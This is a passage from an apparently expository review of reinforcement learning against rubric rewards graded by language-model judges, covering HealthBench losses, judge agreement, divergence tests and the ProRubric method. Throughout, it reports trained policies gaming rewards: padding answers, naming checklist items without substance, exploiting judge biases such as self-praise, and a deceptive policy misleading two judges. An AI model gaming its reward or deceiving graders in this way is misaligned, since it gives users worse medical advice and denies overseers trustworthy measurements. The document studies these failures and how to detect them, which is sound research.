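Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where the loss was much smaller. The judges preferred the base model in 57% of the 718 conversations without ties when they had no rubric, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They say the smaller loss fits HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which penalties carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so they can't have influenced what it wrote. A more likely reason is that its answers grew less than in the first comparison, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

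### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much larger loss on HealthBench. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub for 300 steps and repeated the run with three random seeds. ByteDance's Doubao-mini model supplied the reward.

The study scores the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set supplied the reward, but the coverage criteria are more like the training rubrics.

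Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from roughly 3,000 characters to 11,700. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

When a policy trained on other medical rubrics improves on HealthBench as a whole, as in earlier studies, the improvement may be mostly in coverage, and the overall score can rise even if answers get worse on the consensus criteria.

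One HealthBench user writes only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model's answer runs to 10,890 characters and fails both consensus criteria that apply. The first requires a referral short and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer to ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another case, the trained model doesn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

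Physicians wrote these criteria, but a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. The researchers checked its grades against the physician grades that come with HealthBench. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on the consensus criteria about complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. The physicians had graded HealthBench's own collection of answers, not this policy's, so the check doesn't show how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades text of more than 10,000 characters.

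Two other judges also found a decline, though they disagreed about its size.

| Judge | Appropriateness before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, which may be why its grades show the smallest loss. Doubao-lite gave credit where DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused it on 27.5% of all the consensus criteria that describe desirable content before training, and on 44% to 46% after. No physician has graded the post-training answers to settle which judge is right. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size could be anywhere from modest to severe.

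The decline also came early. In a second set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. A developer could avoid many of the problems with weak judges by stopping training early, because those problems grew later, but stopping early would not have prevented this decline.

Training mainly changed how the policy wrote advice, and doesn't seem to have removed much of its medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger model's fell by 0.2.

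### How easy points can replace an important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum that most rubric rewards use to combine criteria. It lets an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting others, which the study calls compensation.

In an invented example, a user describes crushing chest pain, and the rubric gives equal weight to six criteria: telling the user to call an ambulance, explaining possible causes, listing other warning signs, describing the tests a hospital might run, suggesting questions for the doctor and giving advice on preventing heart disease. One answer meets only the first three criteria and earns 0.50. A second answer covers everything except the ambulance and earns 0.83. GRPO would make the second answer more likely, even though it omits the advice that could save the user's life.

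Real rubrics use unequal weights, but long lists still dilute the important items. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points (4.3% of the total), while repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

The researchers checked this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100, changed.

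| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Rephrase the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

Naming one item raised the reward far more than rephrasing did, so random variation in the judging is unlikely to explain the increase. Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rephrasing did. If these two effects add up, an answer that dropped this advice and named one extra item would gain about 6 points.

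### Is compensation the right explanation?

The edits show that the reward makes a bad trade possible, but not that the policy learned to make it. The study's own examples suggest a somewhat different problem. An answer that mentions 911 after 2,165 characters still includes the referral, so it would probably earn credit for that and more for everything around it. But the user has to read that far to find the referral, and the training rubric has no criterion that penalizes this. This is closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important faults.

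Another experiment counts against the simplest version of compensation. If the policy neglected critical advice because the reward for it was too small, raising that reward should help. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria marked as critical and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. Appropriateness was 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Tripling may not have been enough, since many minor criteria still had positive weights, but the result gives no sign that better weights alone would solve the problem.

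Length alone doesn't explain the decline either. Halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter, at about 6,800 characters, but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen if training didn't make answers longer.

Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Keeping the ordinary sum but adding one criterion, which required the policy to answer the question and stay within its scope, recovered nearly as much. Both changes left coverage slightly higher, but neither restored appropriateness to its starting level. So both the sum and the gaps in the rubric contribute to the problem.

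### Why medicine and writing come out differently

Models trained against rubrics don't lose rubric-free comparisons on every kind of task, which suggests that this training doesn't always make answers worse elsewhere. The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, general dialogue and writing, and two judges compared each with the untrained model. The judges' instructions mentioned usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and unnecessary length. The first two columns of results leave out ties and pairs where a judge's preference changed when the order of the answers changed.

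| Domain | Base model's wins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base model's wins, GPT-5.6-luna | Change on four general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers to 200 prompts in each domain. The four criteria were whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided repetition and unhelpful material, and distinguished supported claims from uncertain ones.

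Both judges favored the base model in medicine and the trained model in writing. In dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly favored the trained model, but GPT-5.6-luna was almost evenly divided, with 99 wins for the trained model, 81 for the base model and no clear winner in 114 comparisons.

The judges seem to disagree in science about how much completeness is worth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 comparisons. But when it graded those answers only on repetition and unhelpful material, no more than 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It preferred the fuller answers despite failing them for padding, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the shorter ones. Scientists might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro when they want a thorough overview and disagree when they have a narrow question. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also leaned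 toward the base model in science, but it comes from the same company as GPT-5.6-luna and may share its preferences.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries to explain the pattern by what each domain's rubrics reward. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no clear effect in writing or science. Science criteria tend to require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so the policy can't satisfy them just by naming an item. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four domains, by 10.8 points in science and by 17.9 to 22.7 in the others. On this account, answers worsened most in medicine because the policy could gain from both shortcuts, while science answers were harmed only by the second.

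This account does not fit the results for writing. Adding unrequested material raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, but it did more harm on the repetition criterion in writing than in any other domain. If the account were right, training should have made the writing policy worse, but the policy improved. The researchers suggest that it may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. They tested this and found that placement made little difference, and they leave the question open.

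The rubrics also differ in form. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 criteria with only positive weights. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's form.

One plausible reason for the difference is that unnecessary paragraphs delay someone deciding what to do about a sick child, while someone reading a story may welcome more detail. The untrained model also had more room to improve in writing, where its score on the four criteria was lowest, at 38.9 compared with 50.0 in medicine.

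The human ratings fit this pattern, though they are limited. Readers preferred the trained models' stories. The research plans showed the pattern mildly. They improved on the listed points by becoming more complete, but they also became less feasible, and the experts cared more about the gain in completeness. No comparable human study exists for the long medical answers, where the model judges found the greatest harm.

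### Adjusting HealthBench scores for length

OpenAI, which created HealthBench, has changed how it reports the scores because of answer length. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* of April 2026, OpenAI explains that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria. A developer can therefore raise a score with longer answers that are no more useful or safe. The company ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how scores changed with length, and now reports

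$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - k\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the average length in characters. The penalty $k$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its harder subset, 1.47 for a version based on clinicians' work and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher raw HealthBench score than GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's averaged 2,904. After adjustment, GPT-5 led 57.7 to 50.9.

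OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the same method. The adjustment raises the score of GPT-5.3 Instant, whose short answers averaged 1,724 characters, from 47.9 to 49.6. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, also lists a June 2026 adjusted score for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder subset, the adjustment raises that model's score from 31.1 to 33.1.

The formula removes most of the reported gain for the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with gpt-oss-120b. The raw HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points, from 21.2 to 30.8, as answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The adjusted score rose by 1.4 points, from 20.8 to 22.2. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI calculated the penalty from its own, much stronger models. Extra text from a small model probably meets fewer criteria, in which case the formula subtracts too much. The formula also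 subtracts the same amount for 500 characters of necessary advice as for 500 characters of padding, so it can't show whether the longer answers helped anyone.

The small penalty for the consensus criteria means that longer answers from OpenAI's models scored slightly better on those criteria. If the same trend held for Qwen3-4B, an extra 8,700 characters would have raised its appropriateness score by about 3.5 points, but the score fell by 28.1 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grading. None of the OpenAI models in these comparisons averaged 5,000 characters, so the trend may not hold for answers of 11,700. But it is consistent with the experiment that limited length during training, in which much shorter answers scored almost as badly. Longer answers can evidently keep the important advice clear, but the trained policy's answers often did not.

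## Can a second judge confirm that a gain is real?

Most of the gains described so far were measured with grades from a model other than the training judge. Researchers who think the gains are real treat those grades as confirmation, while skeptics suspect that two language models can make the same mistakes. A second judge provides stronger evidence when it makes fewer errors and shares fewer of them with the first judge.

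### Independent and shared errors

In the equation that Wang, Hao and colleagues use for a judge's score, random errors mostly cancel out over many answers, so during training the average score changes by

$$\Delta J = \Delta q + \Delta B$$

where $q$ is true quality and $B$ is the judge's bias toward the policy's answers. A second judge measures the real gain only if its own bias stays about the same while the policy changes. The gains that two judges report differ by $\Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2$, so a bias that grows equally in both doesn't show up in the comparison.

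In this invented example, a policy has newly earned credit on 1,000 criteria, of which 600 credits are deserved and 400 are mistakes by the training judge. A second judge accepts 90% of the deserved credits. It also accepts every mistaken credit that comes from an error it shares with the training judge, and 10% of the other mistaken credits.

| Mistakes due to a shared error | Deserved credits accepted | Mistaken credits accepted | Share of all credits accepted | Share of accepted credits that are deserved |
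|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 40 | 58% | 93% |
| 200 of 400 | 540 | 220 | 76% | 71% |
| All 400 | 540 | 400 | 94% | 57% |

Before the check, 60% of the credits were deserved. The second judge raises that figure to 93% if its errors are independent of the first judge's. If it makes all the same errors as the first judge, the figure falls slightly, because it catches no undeserved credits and rejects some deserved ones. The two judges agree most often when they make the same errors, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the credits are deserved.

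More judges help only if their errors differ. A majority vote of three judges would accept about 11 of the 400 mistaken credits if their errors were independent, but all 400 if the judges shared the same weakness. Judges do sometimes share errors. For example, the deceptive Llama policy trained by Liu and colleagues misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel from three companies, which should make shared errors less common.

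A second judge also becomes less independent when developers use it to make choices. If they keep the checkpoint it scores highest, its errors affect which policy they report. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by using Claude-4-Sonnet to choose a checkpoint and human experts to test it.

### How often judges agree with people

A second judge also has to be accurate. Researchers usually check this by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers. The results are easier to interpret if we also know how often people agree with one another.

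| Task and study | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Fein and colleagues | 73% for the best general model, 78% after special training | No figure |
| Medical advice, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect | 0.65 |
| Research reports, Lv and colleagues | 60.8% with GPT-5's rubrics, 65.7% with learned rubrics | 71.4% |
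| Research plans, Goel and colleagues | 75% for GPT-5-Thinking, 50% for Claude-4-Sonnet | About 55% |
| Claims in weather reports, Yu and colleagues | 63% | 46–57% |

The studies measured agreement in different ways, so we can't use the table to rank the tasks by agreement. The human figure for research plans is an estimate that assumes every expert had to choose one plan. All three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 goals, and on each of the other 67 only one of the three pairs agreed.

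For plans and weather claims, the judge's figure measures its agreement with the majority of experts. A majority is easier to match than a single expert because it evens out individual mistakes, so GPT-5-Thinking could match the majority more often than the experts matched one another without being a better reviewer.

For stories, Fein and colleagues used r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. In each of the 2,480 test pairs, one story received clearly more upvotes even though it was posted later. The preferred story was originally the longer one in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the preferred story 73% of the time, compared with 58% and 60% for two small open models. Judges that the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%.

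It is hard to say how close 78% is to the best possible result. Upvotes combine many readers' reactions and also depend on when a story was posted and the author's reputation. In the story study by Motwani and colleagues, all three professional annotators agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, which implies that two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average. If readers agree that often about Reddit stories too, judges still have some room to improve, but the two studies used different stories and readers.

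On HealthBench, the judge comes close to the average physician, but only on the 34 shared criteria. The figures for research reports don't measure how well a judge catches false claims, because Lv and colleagues had already removed reports with obvious factual errors.

### Two judges that leave a comparison open

*Autorubric* shows that a second judge can fail to settle a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three commercial research systems on 65 questions about AI research. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria (kappa 0.53). The last column below shows the scores published by the benchmark's creators, who used an older Claude model as the judge.

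| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Both newer judges ranked Google's system first, while the older judge scored OpenAI's slightly higher. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). The newer judges' scores for OpenAI's system differed by 0.15, about twice the larger of the two leads they gave Google's system.

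The judges disagreed most often on criteria that called for critical analysis, differing 27.9% of the time, compared with 14–15% on criteria about listing items or going into depth. A second judge therefore seems more useful for confirming that a report contains something than for confirming that its analysis is good. Without expert grades for the same reports, nobody can tell which judge was right. The comparison involves three finished products, but a gain of 0.04 to 0.07 from training would be just as hard to confirm this way.

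### Does a more accurate judge make a better reward?

A judge that agrees with people on a fixed set of answers may still be unreliable on the answers it scores highest. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write dozens of new stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of their trained judges picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 online readers compared each pair and chose the story the judge had picked as best 56.4% of the time.

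Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge works on new stories, and 56.4% is better than chance. But these pairs should have been easy, because the judge had scored the two stories further apart than any others. Part of the drop from 78% comes from counting individual readers, who are harder to predict than a large number of votes. GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's stories may also resemble one another more than stories by different people do. But picking the highest-scoring of many stories is a mild version of what reinforcement learning does, and after it the judge predicted readers' choices only slightly better than chance. The judge also scored between 47% and 54% on four of five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of edited text by language models.

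Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the connection between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness more directly. They trained two policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge, and repeated the training with different grading instructions. To measure accuracy, they compared each judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers with the combined verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. To measure usefulness, they had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained policies on four test sets.

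| Grading instruction | Judge's accuracy | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Lower in all four settings with gpt-oss-20b, mixed with Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with gpt-oss-20b |
| Give the verdict before the explanation, rather than after it or with none | Highest in 5 of 8 settings | Highest in 12 of 16, counting ties |
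| Grade all criteria in one request instead of separately | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 6 of 16 comparisons |

Surprisingly, in the first row, with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts but usually produced a better policy. The likely reason is that ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting, and GRPO learns nothing from ties. For example, if six of eight answers earn 0.8 and the others earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied.

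By contrast, grading all the criteria at once produced more ties. In science, with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of tied pairs for the larger policy rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. In 33.8% of that policy's groups, all eight answers earned the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a better judge isn't always more useful in training. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that two kinds of judge with similar accuracy led to opposite results, but the new evidence is modest. If neither kind of grading were better, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time. Many of the differences were also no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy measure changed with the instructions, too. A rating earned partial credit for being close to the reference models' average, while a true-or-false verdict was either right or wrong.

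The study also shows how hard it is to find an independent grader. The final grader, gpt-oss-120b, was one of the three models used to define accuracy, and it belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-20b. Some of the apparent benefit of training with gpt-oss-20b could come from similarities in how the two models grade. The choice of judge sometimes made little difference. With true-or-false grading, switching from Qwen2.5-3B to gpt-oss-20b raised the older policy's HealthBench score from 0.140 to 0.158, but the newer one's only from 0.260 to 0.261.

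Zhang and colleagues also used judges to select answers without any training. On average, gpt-oss-120b graded the judge's pick from four answers 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and its pick from 40 answers 17.2 points higher. Because the policy's parameters never changed, it could not learn to exploit the judge. The result is good evidence that two models can agree on which of a policy's ordinary answers best meet a rubric, but it doesn't show that they would remain as reliable after hundreds of training steps had changed those answers.

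### What the divergence test can detect

Tracking two judges' scores throughout training is more informative than comparing them once at the end. Yang and colleagues propose a divergence test that uses only whether each judge's score rises or falls. If one score rises while the other falls, $\Delta B$ can't be zero for both judges.

Yang and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3 policies of three sizes, in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second judge.

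| Policy | Medicine, best score from Claude | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score from Claude | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The best of about 30 noisy scores will be higher than a later average even if quality never changes, so the declines of 3 to 5 points in medicine are weaker evidence than those of 16 to 22 points in science. Nearly all of these results also come from a single training run per setting.

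Random disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap between the two judges in science. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria for the largest policy's answers, while Claude accepted 46.0%. Claude accepted a criterion and GPT-4o-mini rejected it in only 0.1% of cases. A person can also see, without relying on either judge, that every answer late in the run reached the maximum length and that many consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

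The test can still miss a problem or raise a false alarm, depending on how each judge's bias changes.

| True quality | Training judge's bias | Second judge's bias | What the scores do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Constant | Constant | Both rise |
| Constant | Grows | Grows | Both rise |
| Falls | Grows enough to hide the fall | Constant | They diverge |
| Rises | Constant | Turns against a harmless change in style | They may diverge |

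When the training judge and the gold judge share a bias, a policy that increasingly exploits it can raise both scores, just as a real gain would. The divergence test would not have caught the deceptive Llama policy, for example, because both judges gave it high scores. The test can also miss exploitation that happens alongside real improvement, because both scores then rise, though at different speeds.

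When the two judges' scores diverge, the test doesn't show which judge changed. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is therefore strongest in science, where the faults are visible in the text.

### A second judge tested on known biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias to each run: a bonus for certain words, closing good wishes, self-praise or a fixed structure. Their results therefore also show whether other graders detected the damage.

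The policies below were trained on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions. IFBench uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, while Arena-Hard and WritingBench use language models to grade answers.

| Qwen3-4B policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
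| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a fixed structure | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Compared with training without a bonus, the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's IFBench score by nearly 10 points but raised its Arena-Hard score by 2. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the habits it learned also earned higher scores from Arena-Hard's judge. Alternatively, the policy may have kept the skills that Arena-Hard tests. Its WritingBench score fell, as did the Arena-Hard score of a self-praising policy trained on HealthBench conversations. Whether a second judge detects a problem can therefore depend on the benchmark as well as the bias.

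The timing of exploitation gives another reason to expect judges to share errors. The researchers compared how often good and poor answers contained the rewarded feature during the first 60 steps of each run, before exploitation began. In the two runs where good answers were at least as likely as poor ones to contain it, exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. In the two self-praise runs, where the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half those in a poor one, exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. Other judges may also have learned to reward a feature that often accompanies good writing. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, and the researchers didn't test whether judges share these biases.

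The clean score in these comparisons also came from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the model's grading but doesn't test the rubrics, since the researchers used the same ones.

### Looking for changes instead of regrading

A second model can also look for changes in the policy's writing without rescoring the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log and estimates when exploitation began. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, measures how common that feature is at different training steps, and narrows the search.

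To judge the agent's estimates, the researchers set a reference step for each run, the point at which the bonus had noticeably inflated the average score and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. This step depended on the thresholds they used, so they also gave a range, which was 4 steps wide in one run and 142 in another.

| Detector | Runs detected | Average distance from the reference step |
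|---|---|---|
| Agent using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| General coding agent using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps |
| General coding agent using Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Qwen3.5-plus reading each sampled step separately | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, in the runs it detected |

The last detector read three answers from each of 16 steps but did not compare the steps. It still missed three runs when it was also given the training scores. A polite closing sentence is suspicious only if it appears in far more answers than it did earlier in training. An ordinary second judge has the same disadvantage, because it grades each answer without access to the policy's earlier answers.

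The agent cost about five cents per run, far less than grading every answer with a panel of frontier models. But all six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias, with obvious effects on the text, while a real judge may have many subtler biases. The agent was less reliable at explaining the exploitation than at identifying when it began. In the HealthBench run with a bonus for self-praise, a version using a different Qwen model came within one step of the reference but wrongly attributed the exploitation to a formatting template.

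## Do the losses come from the method or from badly built rewards?

If a better reward removes the losses, the problem was the old reward rather than training with a judge. The most detailed evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which changed one part of its medical training at a time and checked whether appropriateness (the score on the physicians' consensus criteria) recovered.

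### Changes that did not help

Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference, and neither did tripling the weight of critical criteria. The researchers also tried penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
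|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, weak drift penalty (0.005) | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| Weighted sum, medium drift penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

The weak and medium penalties eliminated most of the gain in coverage and did little to restore appropriateness. The strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, and about a third of the coverage gain remained. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a drift penalty has much the same effect as stopping the run early.

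The researchers also conclude that the judge didn't cause the loss, but they changed only the judge that evaluated the models after training. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84), so the loss is not specific to one evaluation judge. Doubao-mini supplied the reward throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better training judge would have reduced the loss. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a better training judge, the loss in rubric-free ratings was less than half as large.

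In another control, the model trained without a reward by imitating ready-made answers from RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score reached 35.1, compared with 31.9 for the policy trained on the weighted sum. The harm apparently came from letting a policy search for whatever raises the rubric score, since choosing the best of six ordinary answers by that score did none. This comparison is imperfect, because the imitated answers may simply have had a better style than the model could find for itself. Outside medicine, imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond by 12.0 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about seven.

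### How ProRubric combines the criteria

Changing how the reward combined the criteria did help. The researchers recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness by keeping every criterion's wording but giving credit only when a response met all the criteria in a group. Their full method, ProRubric, builds on this idea.

Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the group takes on the combined weight of its criteria. A group earns that weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

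$$r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k} W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their combined weight and $W$ is the total weight of all groups. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. One zero makes the product zero, so an answer that meets nine of ten criteria in a group scores zero for that group. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and returns one verdict for the group.

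Grouping criteria can't penalize a fault that none of them mentions, so each paragraph ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all credit for the group no matter what else the answer contains.

The invented chest-pain example shows the effect. It has six equally weighted criteria. The short answer met three, including the advice to call an ambulance, and the long answer met all but the ambulance advice. Suppose the three criteria that the short answer met form one group, and the other three, which cover hospital tests, questions for the doctor and prevention, form a second.

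| Reward | Short answer, with the ambulance | Long answer, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Two groups of three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two groups, with a failure clause | 0.50 | 0 |

Each answer completes one group, so grouping alone gives the two answers equal scores. If the group about tests and prevention also fails when an answer discusses later care without sending the user to emergency care, the long answer loses its remaining credit and GRPO makes the short one more likely.

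Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from meeting a single criterion. Suppose a group has three independent criteria and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each. Going from never to always meeting the third then raises the expected reward by 81% of the group's weight (0.9 × 0.9). If the policy meets the other two only 20% of the time each, the increase is 4%, so it gains little from meeting one easy criterion while usually failing the others.

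For the question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups. Recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, possible causes 118, expected tests 36 and clear communication 20. An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. But the reward adds the groups together, so an answer that failed this group and met the rest would earn 75% of the points.

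The researchers also tried their earlier edits on the new rewards. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

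ProRubric greatly reduced the reward for naming an item and penalized needless tests. But deleting the most important advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, so the new reward gives only a weak incentive to include it.

### How much ProRubric recovered

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
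| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric scored 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and also had higher coverage. It scored higher with all three random seeds, by 7.7 to 15.5 points, but recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost with the weighted sum. With Qwen3-8B, it recovered about half of the loss, scoring 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum and 62.5 for the untrained model.

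ProRubric's shorter answers don't fully explain the difference. With both policies limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

In medicine, a much simpler reward did as well as ProRubric. The judge read the whole checklist and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which is close to the variant that Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work best. Giving partial credit within ProRubric's groups made little difference, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. None of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. In science, ProRubric did better, recovering 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost on four general criteria, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

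ProRubric reduced the losses on those general criteria in every domain that had them.

| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded these results, which could have favored the method. In one medical run, Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, and the appropriateness score changed by less than two points.

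### Is the remaining gap a trade-off?

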